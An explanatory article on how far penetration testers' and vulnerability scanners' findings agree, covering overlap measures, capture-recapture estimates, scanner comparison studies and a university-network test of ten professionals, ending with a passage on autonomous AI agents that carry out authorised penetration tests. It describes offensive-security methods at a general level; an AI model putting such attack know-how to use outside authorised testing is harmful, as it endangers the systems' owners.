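# How consistent are the findings of penetration testers and security scanners?

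## What testers and scanners report, and how agreement is measured

A penetration test is an authorised attempt by people to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, within a scope and time agreed with the client. A vulnerability scanner is a program that looks for weaknesses, either by probing a running system or by matching its software against lists of known flaws. Both produce a list of findings, each describing one vulnerability in the system tested (the target). Companies use these reports to decide what to repair and to show auditors, customers and regulators that a system is reasonably safe.

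That use assumes that a report reflects the target more than the tester. Yet when several testers or scanners examine the same target, their findings differ. Research on how much they differ, and why, is much stronger for individual testers and single tools than for the firms that sell the tests. The question now also arises for AI systems, whose developers commission AI red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system behave in harmful or forbidden ways in order to find its weaknesses. They often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of attack goals) on which the system misbehaved.

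### What each of them delivers

A scanner runs a stored set of checks. It contacts every service it can reach on the target, notes the software and version running, sends test inputs and compares the responses with known patterns. Many of its findings are only probable. A patch can fix a flaw without changing the version number, so a server that reports an old version may not be vulnerable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accordingly classes scanning among the techniques that identify potential vulnerabilities, and penetration testing among those that corroborate them. A penetration tester usually starts with a scan, tries to exploit what it found, and then looks for flaws that scanners handle badly, such as an online shop that lets one customer open another customer's invoices.

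Testing takes paid time, and NIST notes that tests often have a narrow scope because time is short, while attackers can take as long as they like. The purpose of the test also affects what testers report. The aim of a covert test, which the client's IT staff do not know about, is to show what damage an intruder could do. The testers normally exploit the most rudimentary weaknesses that let them in and do not try to list every vulnerability. Two competent teams with different briefs will therefore write different reports on the same network.

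Kandyce Young, in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a presentation for the council that writes the security rules for payment cards, says that a penetration test is not a scan. The tester attempts to exploit vulnerabilities, and the test complements scans without replacing them. The services on the market are harder to tell apart. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), a study based on interviews with 54 people from British testing firms, their clients and coordinating bodies, Knowles, Baron and McGarr ask how much manual checking turns a scan into something more, and whether a test must include exploitation to count as a penetration test. Practitioners have argued over this for years. Some of the difference between two "penetration tests" may arise because one of them is essentially a scan.

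Several published methods and schemes try to impose some order, and their names recur throughout the literature:

- OSSTMM, the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual, is a general manual for security testing that NIST describes as widely used.
- The OWASP testing guide, in full OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide*, is a free guide to testing web applications and web services, written by professionals and volunteers of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project.
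- PTES, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, covers an engagement from the first talks with the client to the final report; it stands beside OSSTMM and the NIST guide in OWASP's *Penetration Testing Methodologies*, a list of recognised methods.
- NIST SP 800-115, the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), is the US government's guide, written for federal agencies and open to anyone else who wants it.
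- PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, obliges organisations that handle card data to have their systems scanned and tested; the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) supplements it without changing its requirements.
- CHECK is a British government scheme that certifies testing firms and offers qualifications for individual testers.
- CREST, originally the Council of Registered Ethical Security Testers, is an industry body that does the same for the wider market.

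### Four things that can differ

Two firms that test the same online shop can report different results for several reasons. They may have examined different pages, for example because only one received a login for the administrators' pages. They may have found different flaws on the pages that both examined. One may report a weakness in the search box, while the other tried the same input and judged it harmless. They may also agree that a flaw is real but rate its severity differently.

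Severity ratings can decide the outcome of an audit. The usual scale is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. According to Young, passing the external scans that PCI DSS requires means repairing every vulnerability scored above 3.9. If two assessors find the same flaw and one scores it 3.8 and the other 4.2, the client would pass with the first and fail with the second.

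Two assessors disagree if they dispute whether a flaw is real or how severe it is, since both cannot be right. Assessors who examine different things or find different flaws do not disagree in this sense, because a tester who leaves a flaw out of a report has not denied that it exists.

### The measures

Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities in a target that a tester or tool finds. A finding is valid if a check confirms that it is a real vulnerability, and a false positive if the check shows that it is not. The standard measure of agreement between two reports is overlap, or the Jaccard index, which is the number of findings they share divided by the number of distinct findings in the two combined. It equals 1 when the reports list the same findings and 0 when they share none.

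Run-to-run variation is the difference between results when the same tool runs again on the same target. Comparing two tools requires knowing this variation first, since if two runs of one tool overlap by only 0.7, an overlap of 0.7 with another tool is no evidence that the tools differ. Human testers have no exact equivalent, because a person who repeats a test remembers the previous attempt.

All of these numbers, except the count of false positives, depend on when two findings count as the same. If one tester writes "outdated server software" and another lists six separate flaws in that software, that could count as one match, six, or none. The problem is worst in fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program masses of malformed input until it crashes. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) notes that it is not obvious when two crashes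 come from the same vulnerability. A stricter matching rule lowers the measured overlap between two reports, even though the findings themselves haven't changed.

### Why good testers can disagree

Suppose two testers each find 10 of a target's 20 vulnerabilities at random. On average, the second tester finds half of the 10 that the first found, so they share 5 findings. Each also has 5 that the other lacks, which makes 15 distinct findings and a Jaccard index of 5/15, or one third.

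The low overlap comes entirely from incomplete search. The two testers are equally good and their reports don't contradict each other, though most clients would find that number alarming. A recall of one half is a fair assumption. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review of software inspection, in which people read code and design documents for defects. The inspections found 57% of the defects on average.

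If two testers search independently and each finds a fraction r of the flaws (their recall), both will find r² of the flaws on average and together they will find 2r − r², so the expected Jaccard index is about r/(2 − r). The index is about 0.67 for testers who each find 80% of the flaws, and about 0.18 for testers who each find 30%.

Agreement also varies by chance. In the example with 20 flaws, about 98% of random pairs share between 3 and 7 findings, giving a Jaccard index between 0.18 and 0.54. A single comparison of two testers on one target is therefore very weak evidence of how consistent testers are in general.

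### Estimating what both testers missed

Overlap has a second use. It allows an estimate of how many flaws nobody has found, by a method that biologists call capture-recapture. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, a column for people who measure security, explains it with frogs. Catch n1 frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. A week later catch n2 frogs and count the number m that carry a mark. If the marked frogs have mixed with the rest, the marked share of the second catch should equal the marked share of the pond:

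m / n2 = n1 / N, and so N = n1 × n2 / m.

If the first catch is 41 frogs and the second is 62, 6 of them marked, the formula gives about 424 frogs. The formula is unreliable on small samples, so Geer recommends a corrected version, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 377. For the two testers, the plain formula gives 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, the true number.

El Emam and Laitenberger derive the same formula in a way that makes its main assumption easier to see. The flaws fall into four groups: 5 that both testers found, 5 that only the first found, 5 that only the second found, and an unknown number that neither found. If the testers are independent, meaning that whether one finds a flaw gives no information about whether the other does, the unknown group must have (5 × 5)/5 = 5 members. Adding these to the 15 known flaws gives 20 again.

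Independence is a strong condition, and the formula has others. The set of flaws must stay the same between the two tests, so the estimate is unreliable if the client fixes anything after the first report. Every flaw must be equally likely to be found. The lists must contain no false positives, and shared findings must be matched correctly. If the two testers word 2 of their 5 shared findings so differently that nobody matches them, m falls to 3 and the estimate rises from 20 to 33. Unequal skill alone does not bias the estimate. If one tester finds 16 of the 20 flaws and the other finds 5, they will share 4 on average, and 16 × 5 / 4 is still 20.

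The estimate is too low when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose every tester finds the 8 easiest of the 20 flaws, plus 2 of the remaining 12 at random. Two testers still report 10 findings each, but they now share 8.3 on average, and the estimate is 12. The estimate is too high when the testers specialise in different areas. Suppose 10 of the flaws are in the network configuration and 10 are in the web application, and each tester finds 8 of the 10 in their own field and 2 of the 10 in the other's. They share only 3.2 on average, and the estimate rises to 31. In every row of the table below, the target has 20 flaws and each tester finds 10.

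| How the testers search | Shared findings | Distinct findings | Jaccard index | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally likely | 5 | 15 | 0.33 | 20 |
| Everyone finds the easy flaws | 8.3 | 11.7 | 0.71 | 12 |
| Each tester has a speciality | 3.2 | 16.8 | 0.19 | 31 |

The pair whose findings agreed most missed more than 8 flaws, compared with about 3 for the pair of specialists, whose findings barely overlapped. A client who pays for two tests should therefore prefer the specialists.

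Epidemiologists, who use the formula to estimate patient numbers from incomplete registers, know both errors well. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that the hospital doctors whose diagnoses feed one database are often the people who notify the others, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Penetration testers who all begin with the same scanner have much the same problem. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* reports the opposite error. Breast cancer cases from a screening programme and cases that doctors had discussed at team meetings overlapped less than chance would predict. The formula gave 958 cases, but about 803 after the researchers merged those two lists and compared them with a third. They could detect the problem only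 because they had the third list, since two lists alone can't show whether they are independent.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested the method on software inspections in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. They used results from software professionals at a NASA centre who had read requirements documents with a known number of defects, and applied several versions of the formula to every possible combination of inspectors. The typical estimate was too low, and no version was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best version was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, versions that allow for some defects being easier to find than others came within 5 to 16%. Attacks on a live system may behave differently from document inspections. Still, easy flaws and shared tools also push estimates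 down, so an estimate from two penetration tests is better read as a rough minimum than as a count.

Geer proposed hiring three or more independent penetration testers for the same target as a first step towards such numbers. At the time, he knew of nobody who had used the method specifically on undiscovered vulnerabilities. This is partly because few clients will pay for four tests of one system.

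### Planted flaws and real ones

Researchers can avoid the estimate by building a seeded target, a system with vulnerabilities planted in it. Because they know what was planted, they can calculate recall and false positives directly. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions that managers can also plant vulnerabilities in their own software to see what share their security testers find.

The weakness of seeded applications is that they are unrealistic. Briand and colleagues report that Musa, a specialist in software reliability, objected that it is hard to plant defects that resemble natural ones and that planted defects are much easier to find. Seeded applications are also usually small, and a vendor who knows of one can tune a scanner to it. High recall on a seeded application may therefore not carry over to a company's own systems.

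Real targets have genuine flaws and obstacles, but nobody has a full list of the flaws. Researchers can check findings one by one to identify false positives, and they can measure overlap, but they cannot measure recall. The usual substitute is to pool everything that anyone found and treat the pool as the full list, which overstates everyone's recall. In the first row of the table, each tester has 10 of the 15 pooled findings, so apparent recall is 67% when true recall is 50%. In the second row, apparent recall is 86%.

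The NASA documents illustrate a compromise. Their defects were mistakes the developers made in the ordinary course of work, not planted ones, and later stages of the project revealed them. A tester can likewise work on an old version of a real program whose flaws have since become public. Recall is then measured only against the flaws somebody eventually found, which are presumably easier to find.

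## Automated scanners run on the same target

Scanners should be easier to compare than human testers, because a researcher can restore the target to exactly the same state before every run, and a program doesn't get tired or remember its last attempt. If two scanners still produce different lists of findings, the difference must come from how the programs work, their settings or the data they use.

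Researchers have tested web scanners, which look for unrecorded flaws in a website's own code, and scanners that match software against lists of known flaws. The list-matching scanners have disagreed with one another at least as much as the web scanners have, although they might be expected to give nearly identical results.

### Eleven web scanners on one application

In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna tested eleven web scanners on WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site where visitors can register, upload pictures, comment on them and buy high-quality copies. They built the site for the test, so no vendor could have tuned a scanner to it in advance. It contains 16 planted vulnerabilities, ten of which an attacker can reach without logging in.

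The researchers ran each scanner in three ways. First they gave it only the address of the home page. Next they added a valid username and password. Finally a person browsed the site through the scanner, visiting every vulnerable page, uploading a picture, buying one and applying a discount coupon, and the scanner then used a recording of that session to test the site.

| Scanner | Price at the time | Flaws found from the home page alone | Flaws found in any run | False positives (home page / login / guided) |
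|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acunetix | $4,995–6,350 | 6 | 6 | 1 / 7 / 4 |
| AppScan | $17,550–32,500 | 5 | 5 | 11 / 20 / 26 |
| Burp | £125 | 4 | 6 | 1 / 2 / 6 |
| Grendel-Scan | free | 0 | 2 | 15 / 16 / 16 |
| Hailstorm | $10,000 | 1 | 4 | 3 / 11 / 3 |
| Milescan | $495–1,495 | 1 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| N-Stalker | $899–6,299 | 3 | 6 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| NTOSpider | $10,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 / 1 / 3 |
| Paros | free | 2 | 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
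| w3af | free | 3 | 5 | 1 / 1 / 9 |
| Webinspect | $6,000–30,000 | 5 | 6 | 215 / 317 / 297 |

No scanner found more than 6 of the 16 flaws, and all eleven together found 8. A group of students with average security skills found 15.

The scanners found an average of 3 flaws each when given only the home page. Giving them a login added 5 detections in total across the eleven products, and guiding them through the site added another 12. Acunetix, AppScan and NTOSpider gained nothing from either step, while Hailstorm went from 1 flaw to 4. Two testing firms using the same product could therefore report quite different findings, depending on whether the operator gave it a login and guided it through the site.

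Price was a poor guide to how many flaws a scanner found. Burp cost £125 and found as many as Webinspect, which cost up to $30,000. AppScan was the most expensive product and found 5 flaws, the same number as the free w3af.

These results are for software from about 2009, tested on a single site whose obstacles the researchers chose. One of the planted flaws sits behind Flash, which browsers no longer run. The detection rates are therefore very weak evidence about the scanners on sale now. The reasons for the misses are more useful, because most of them come from the difficulty of scanning itself.

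### Why web scanners diverge

A web scanner works in three steps. A crawler follows links to collect the site's pages and every place where a visitor can enter something. An attack module sends test inputs to those places, and an analysis module checks the responses for signs of a flaw. The scanner reports a flaw only if all three steps succeed, so if each step works 7 times in 10, it reports about a third of the flaws.

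**Crawling.** The site's guestbook had a stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker leave a message containing code that runs in the browser of everyone who reads it. Six scanners missed it when they started from the home page. Burp and N-Stalker didn't recognise the comment box as an input field, so they never submitted a complete entry. Grendel-Scan and Milescan submitted no forms unless a person did so first. The form required both a name and a comment, and w3af left one blank while it tested the other. Hailstorm filled in both fields but attacked neither, probably because its default "turbo" mode skipped the form to save time. Its vendor claimed that this mode caught 95% of vulnerabilities.

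Modern sites also build many of their links with JavaScript, so a crawler that only reads the page's text will miss them. On a separate test of link-finding, 24 of the 54 tasks required the scanner to run or analyze JavaScript. Webinspect completed all 24, and Acunetix and NTOSpider each missed one. AppScan, Grendel-Scan, Milescan and w3af did not process JavaScript in this way. Crawlers can also get stuck on sites with endless pages. WackoPicko has a calendar in which every day links to the next, and Grendel-Scan ran out of memory trying to visit every page. The researchers had to remove the calendar before the scan could finish.

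**Logging in.** Five of the eleven scanners created an account by themselves. None of the five reported a flaw in how the site handled a new user's first name, which was visible only to someone with an account. Another flaw was behind the administrators' login. The researchers withheld that password because a scanner with administrator access might delete users. A real client would probably withhold it too, so the scanner would miss the same flaw.

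**Pages that depend on earlier actions.** To post a comment on a picture, a user writes it, previews it and confirms. The preview page made any code in the comment harmless, but the final page did not. Many scanners save time by dropping an attack once the site neutralises their input, so most of them probably stopped at the preview. Webinspect posted a comment containing a working attack but failed to report it.

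No scanner could upload a picture without human help. Even after a person showed them how, only AppScan and Webinspect could do it. Hailstorm, N-Stalker and NTOSpider couldn't pass on a picture that the person uploaded through them, because of faults in their own browsers or proxies. None of the eleven scanners therefore detected the flaw in the upload form.

Scanners found different flaws partly because they sent different attack inputs. One WackoPicko form let an attacker run commands on the server, but the page never displayed the output. Only Burp found this flaw, by sending a command that takes a long time to run and detecting that the page responded slowly. Another page revealed private files only if the attacker added a special character to cut off the ending the site attached to each file name. Most scanners sent the right file name without that character and missed the flaw.

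The scanners also differed in how much work they did. N-Stalker sent more than 1,000 requests to every vulnerable page it could reach without logging in, while Grendel-Scan never sent more than 50 to any page. Scanners that did more work did not reliably find more flaws. Burp finished in 74 seconds and found as many flaws as N-Stalker, which ran for hours.

Scanners can misjudge a site's response to a test, which leads to both missed vulnerabilities and false positives. NTOSpider guessed the administrator's password, "admin", and logged in, but it did not report the weak password, apparently because its analysis did not recognise that the login had succeeded. Some scanners sent file names as test inputs and, when the guestbook displayed them as ordinary text, reported that the server was leaking the location of its files. They made the same mistake with ordinary links written in a particular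 style. Webinspect did so in both cases, which account for most of its hundreds of false alarms.

No scanner could find two of the flaws, because the site was technically working as written. A customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the price reached zero, and anyone who had the address of a high-quality picture could open it without paying. Detecting these flaws requires understanding that a coupon should work only once and that the pictures are for sale. Developers now hope that tools built on language models can provide this kind of understanding. The students found the coupon flaw but, like the scanners, missed the picture flaw.

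### Scanners that only look things up

Much business software is now distributed as container images, packages that bundle a program with the libraries it needs. To scan an image, a tool lists the packages inside it, in an inventory called a software bill of materials, and then checks one or more databases for known flaws in those versions. Most known flaws have a CVE number, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Unlike a web application scanner, the tool does not have to crawl pages or devise attacks.

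In *Vexed by VEX Tools* (2025), Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid ran seven such scanners on 48 images from Docker Hub, a public library of containers. They picked 32 images at random, plus 8 that Docker Hub listed as free of vulnerabilities and 8 with the most listed vulnerabilities. They counted two findings as the same if both the flaw's identifier and the affected package matched.

The totals ranged from 191 vulnerabilities for Vexy to 18,680 for DepScan. Every tool reported flaws in the 8 supposedly clean images, with averages from 0.125 to 162 per image. Scout, Docker's own scanner, reported 14 flaws in images for which Docker's website listed none.

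Only one pair of tools agreed well. Trivy and Grype, two popular open-source scanners, had a Jaccard index of 0.694. The next best pair was Trivy and Snyk at 0.379, and 11 of the 21 pairs scored below 0.1. Vexy and Snyk had no findings in common. No vulnerability appeared in all seven reports. The best overlap among any five tools was 3.4% of their combined findings.

The index is low partly because the lists differ in length. Even if all 191 of Vexy's findings were on DepScan's list, the index would be only 0.01, because DepScan's list is about a hundred times as long. But length doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Trivy reported 12,288 flaws, so its index with DepScan could have been as high as 0.66. It was 0.16, which means that DepScan's list contained only about a third of what Trivy found.

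Churakova and colleagues first suspected that the scanners disagreed because of their package inventories, since tools that list different packages will report different flaws. But giving several tools the same inventory did not improve agreement. Trivy and Grype overlapped by 0.694 when each scanned the images in its own way, and by 0.10 or less when they shared an inventory, whichever tool had produced it. The researchers conclude that the quality of the inventory does not explain the disagreement.

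Three of the tools can either scan an image directly or first write an inventory and then scan that. When Trivy did both, the overlap between its two reports was only 0.551, so its direct scan agreed more with Grype's than with its own inventory-based scan. Inventories therefore affect what a tool reports, but the experiment shows that giving every tool the same inventory won't make their reports agree.

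The researchers then checked whether the tools agree on the flaws that matter, leaving aside others such as those a patch has already removed. They kept only the findings that the tools marked as active. In the 32 random images, these still ranged from 1,266 for Scout to 7,767 for Trivy.

Some of the disagreement may also have come from scanners naming the same flaw differently. One flaw in Jinja, a widely used Python library, has different identifiers in the CVE catalogue, GitHub's advisories and Snyk's database, so a strict comparison may count it more than once. When the researchers kept only the findings with CVE numbers, the index for Trivy and Grype rose to 0.76, but it barely changed for most other pairs. More than 90% of the findings of every tool except OSV-Scanner already had CVE numbers.

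The choice of databases best predicted how similar two tools' reports were. The researchers used each tool's documentation to list the databases it consulted, then compared the lists for every pair of tools. The similarity of the databases correlated with the similarity of the reports at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is good evidence but not proof, because the 21 pairs come from only seven tools and so are not independent observations, and the researchers compared the databases by name without looking at their contents. Still, it fits the rest of the results. The tools mostly report what their databases contain, and even the most similar pairs had less than 30% of their databases in common.

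The study did not check whether any finding was correct, so it cannot show whether DepScan found more real flaws than Vexy or only reported more false positives. False positives are common in this kind of work. Churakova and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, mostly of Java software, in which only 34% of 2,505 findings were real.

### When every tool gets the same package list

The container study mixed two tasks, working out which packages are present and deciding which flaws affect them. Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) tested only the second in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They gave five services an identical list of packages and exact version numbers. Three were scanners (Trivy, Snyk and OWASP Dependency-Track) and two were databases that answer queries about packages (Sonatype's OSS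 Index and the GitHub Advisory Database). The reference was a set of 1,000 entries from OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, with 250 each for Java, JavaScript, .NET and Python packages.

Agreement was much better. Trivy found 96% of the entries, GitHub 95%, Dependency-Track 91%, Snyk 90% and OSS Index 61%. In the published counts, Trivy and Snyk shared 866 of the 997 entries that at least one of them found, a Jaccard index of 0.87, compared with 0.38 for the same two products on containers.

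The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 0.87 covers only entries on the reference list. The services also reported hundreds of findings that were not on it, from 237 for OSS Index to 931 for GitHub. Some of these may be wrong, but many could be genuine, because the researchers capped the number of list entries for each type of package and OSV itself is incomplete. Even so, much of the disagreement over containers probably arises before any lookup, when the tools identify what is installed.

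Scanners with similar scores can find different vulnerabilities. Dependency-Track and Snyk had almost the same recall, with no statistically significant difference between them, yet 96 entries appeared only in Dependency-Track's results and 91 only in Snyk's. Results also varied by programming language. Dependency-Track found every Java and JavaScript entry but only 69% of the Python ones, where Snyk found 95%, so the overall ranking is of little use to a company that writes mainly in Python.

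Results can also differ when tools share a data source. Dependency-Track uses OSS Index as one of its sources but missed 50 entries that OSS Index returned when the researchers queried it directly.

The tools gave identical results when run twice within a few hours on 28 March 2026. Rebuilding the reference list with the same settings thirteen days later replaced 32 of its 1,000 entries. When the tools were run again, Trivy also found 10 Java entries that it had missed in March, although the Java part of the list had not changed. Two audits of an unchanged system with the same tool, a fortnight apart, can therefore differ only because a database was updated.

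### Credentials in web pages

A third group of scanners looks for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that developers have left where outsiders can read them. With one organisation's permission, Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 of its web assets and found 113 that sent live credentials to every visitor, usually inside the JavaScript code that the browser downloads. Scanners that read a company's source code can miss these credentials, because the build process often inserts them later. Gorijala listed 194 credentials from these applications and measured how many of them nine scanners could find.

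The best scanner, SecretSifter, found 151, or 78%. TruffleHog found 71, SecretFinder 63, JSluice 62 and Titus 40. The remaining four each found 12 or fewer.

Gorijala discloses that he wrote SecretSifter, and a developer's ranking of his own product is weak evidence. As precautions, he used a version of SecretSifter that he had released before compiling the list, and he gave four of the competing scanners six extra rules that matched the most common types of credential on it. Those rules made a large difference. On a subset of 129 credentials, TruffleHog went from 7% with its normal settings to about 50% with them.

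The size of SecretSifter's lead is still uncertain, and the order of the scanners could be different on another company's websites. All the credentials come from one organisation that relies heavily on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Half of them belong to four types that SecretSifter detected completely and the other eight scanners almost never detected. Two of these types, Azure gateway keys and encrypted settings stored next to the key that unlocks them, account for 91 credentials. The four scanners that received the six extra rules found none of the 91, although the rules included patterns for both types. Gorijala attributes the misses on gateway keys to the scanners' standard rules, which doesn't explain why the added ones failed too.

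SecretFinder and JSluice found nearly the same credentials, differing on only three, but SecretFinder also raised 1,402 false alarms and JSluice 89, so their reports would look very different to the client. The gap in false alarms comes from how strictly each tool filters strings of random-looking characters. Web code is full of such strings, and most of them are harmless labels that the build process generates.

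Gorijala's main claim is that 27 of the 194 credentials, or 13.9%, were missed by every tool. He built the list by having a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, extract candidates from the code, and by adding what a human analyst found by hand. A second model, GPT-5.5, agreed with 207 of the first model's 247 candidates. Only the analyst found those 27, so both the language model and the nine scanners missed them. Another 16 turned up only in the language model's results, so the nine scanners missed 43 credentials in total, or 22%. Both counts are minimums, because the list is probably incomplete.

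### What a second scanner adds

Churakova and colleagues recommend using several scanners whose results overlap little, in order to cover more flaws. Testers with different specialities miss less as a pair for the same reason, but the benefit depends on the extra findings being real. Low overlap is therefore a risky criterion if the findings are not checked. It would make Vexy ideal to pair with almost any other container scanner, although Vexy found very little and may be using too few databases.

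The studies with a reference list give a better test, and they also show how the capture-recapture formula, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, performs on real tools. The table below applies the formula to pairs of tools from these studies, counting only findings on the reference list.

| Pair of tools | Found by each | Found by both | Jaccard index | Estimated total | Actual total |
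|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the four best web scanners | 6 and 6 | at least 4 | at least 0.50 | at most 9 | 16 |
| TruffleHog and SecretFinder (credentials) | 71 and 63 | 63 | 0.89 | 71 | 194 |
| Trivy and Dependency-Track (packages) | 961 and 907 | 891 | 0.91 | 978 | 1,000 |
| Dependency-Track and Snyk (packages) | 907 and 902 | 811 | 0.81 | 1,009 | 1,000 |

The row for web scanners gives limits because the eleven scanners together found only 8 flaws, so any two that found 6 each must have shared at least 4. Two scanners that each found 6 of the site's 16 flaws independently would have an index of about 0.23. The actual scanners agreed far more than that because they were good at finding the same kinds of flaws. A client who ran both would have seen consistent reports and might reasonably have concluded that the site had at most 9 flaws.

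TruffleHog and SecretFinder are a worse case. TruffleHog found everything that SecretFinder found, so the formula gives 71 credentials when the list had 194. SecretSifter found every listed credential that any of the other eight scanners found, so running all nine found no more of the credentials on Gorijala's list than running SecretSifter alone.

A second tool was very useful for finding known flaws in packages. Dependency-Track and Snyk missed different entries, almost exactly as if each missed them at random, and together they found 998 of the 1,000 on the reference list. GitHub's database and Snyk together found 999. Trivy and Dependency-Track overlapped more and together found only 977. Both draw on the US government's vulnerability database, and on the Java and JavaScript packages they reported the same number of findings outside the reference list, which suggests that they were using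 much the same data. A buyer choosing a second tool should therefore ask where each product gets its data.

The 999 is a share of already published flaws. Lookup tools cannot find unreported flaws or any flaw in code that the company wrote itself. The web scanners of 2010 were supposed to cover a company's own code, but the flaws they all missed were largely those that required a login, several steps in the right order, or some idea of what the site was for.

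## Human testers given the same system

Unlike the web scanners, human testers can understand what a site is for. But they cost money, and few organisations will let ten outside testers attack the same live system, so researchers have run few experiments, most of them small or informal. The most informative one took place on a university's network in 2025.

### Ten professionals on one university network

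In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to test the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) in 12 subnets, five of which the testers could reach only through the university's private connection. Every tester received the same instructions, a student-level account and an identical virtual machine loaded with standard hacking tools. The researchers asked each tester to work at least ten hours.

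The researchers planted no vulnerabilities. The university scans its machines every month and sets deadlines for repairs, so the testers were looking for flaws that a reasonably careful organisation had missed.

The ten testers submitted 71 findings, 69 of them valid. The valid findings described 49 different vulnerabilities, so an average of 1.4 testers found each one. The average tester found 6.9 of the 49, or 14%, which overstates recall because the 49 don't include vulnerabilities that every tester missed.

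Most of the testers found the same two flaws. Eight found that anyone on the network could take control of certain Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely. Six found a Dell server whose remote-management controller, iDRAC, still accepted the factory password. Most of the other flaws were found by only one or two testers each.

Lin and colleagues also publish the title of every finding, so the findings can be roughly matched. By title, 41 of the 49 vulnerabilities had only one finder. Matching by title catches only seven of the eight TinyPilot finders, so the counts in the table below are approximate.

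| Tester | Valid findings | Found by no other tester | Severity points | Complexity points | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 11 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| P2 | 8 | 5 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 13 | 10 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 7 | 2 | 41 | 27.4 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 7 | 4 | 39 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| P8 | 4 | 2 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| P9 | 5 | 2 | 24 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| P10 | 6 | 5 | 26 | 13.0 | 39.0 |
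| P6 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 8.4 | 26.4 |
| P7 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The average Jaccard index over the 45 pairs of testers is about 0.10, and 12 pairs have no finding in common. P1 and P4 found the most vulnerabilities, 13 each, and shared none, so a client who hired both would have learned of 26. P6 and P7, who had the two lowest scores, have the highest index, 0.5, but together found only 4 vulnerabilities.

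On average, two of the ten testers chosen at random find about 13 of the 49 vulnerabilities between them, and five find about 27. A tenth tester still adds about 4 to what the other nine find.

The capture-recapture formula is unreliable on these data. Adding up n1 × n2 over all 45 pairs of testers and dividing by the total number of shared findings gives an estimate of 43 vulnerabilities, fewer than the group actually found. Almost three quarters of the shared findings come from the two popular flaws, and without them the same calculation gives about 104. The estimate depends too heavily on those two flaws to be useful as a count, but it does suggest that the testers left many vulnerabilities undiscovered.

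The testers agreed much more on the general state of the network. Every one of them found at least one critical vulnerability that gave administrator-level control of a system, so any of the ten would have correctly told the university that an intruder could get in and do serious damage. But the list of things to repair would have depended heavily on which tester it hired.

### The size of the network and the scoring rule

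Ten hours for 8,000 hosts is 4.5 seconds per host, so the testers had to choose where to look. On a network of that size, two competent people can easily spend the whole period on different machines. The researchers partly attribute the differences in findings to the size of the network. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence of how much findings would differ on a small web application, where every tester visits every page.

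Two other features of the experiment may have reduced the overlap. The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to repair the flaws that testers found, and nobody else can report a flaw once it is fixed. Testers also had instructions to put high-severity flaws first and use their own judgement about what was worth their time. Some probably saw minor weaknesses that a colleague reported but left them out of their own reports.

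The scoring rule affects the ranking, but not the number of findings or the overlap. Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity. A tester who exploited a flaw received the full points for the difficulty of both detection and exploitation. A tester who only confirmed its presence received the detection points minus a fifth of the exploitation points. A flaw rated 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation therefore earned 10 complexity points if exploited and 0.4 if only confirmed.

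This is why P4, with 13 valid findings and the highest severity total, came behind P2, who had 8. P4's complexity score is so low that P4 could have exploited at most three of the 13. Lin and colleagues say they chose the rule deliberately, and that it departs from usual penetration testing practice, which favours flaws that are easy to exploit. A client who mainly wants a long list of flaws to fix might well have preferred P4's report to P2's.

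### The same flaw with different severity ratings

The testers rated the severity of their own findings, and the researchers then assigned final ratings, which differed from the testers' for about a third of the valid findings.

P6 and P7 had the most similar lists, with two findings in common, but they disagreed about the severity of both. One was a default password on the TinyPilot devices, which P6 rated critical and P7 rated informational. The other was a workstation whose screen anyone could view and control without a password. P6 rated it critical, while P7 and the researchers rated it low.

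Three testers found that the university's user directory answered queries from people who had not logged in. P1 rated this medium, P5 high and P3 informational. The final ratings were low for P1 and critical for the other two. The title of P1's finding mentions only anonymous access. P3's adds that the directory exposed 27,000 users, and P5's that it exposed a credential. The testers investigated the weakness to different depths, but a comparison of titles counts their findings as agreement.

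### AI agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out the attack by itself. They built one, ARTEMIS, for the study and tested six from other developers. ARTEMIS uses one model to assign tasks to others, and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations and counted only the first ten hours of each run, to match the time they had given the human testers.

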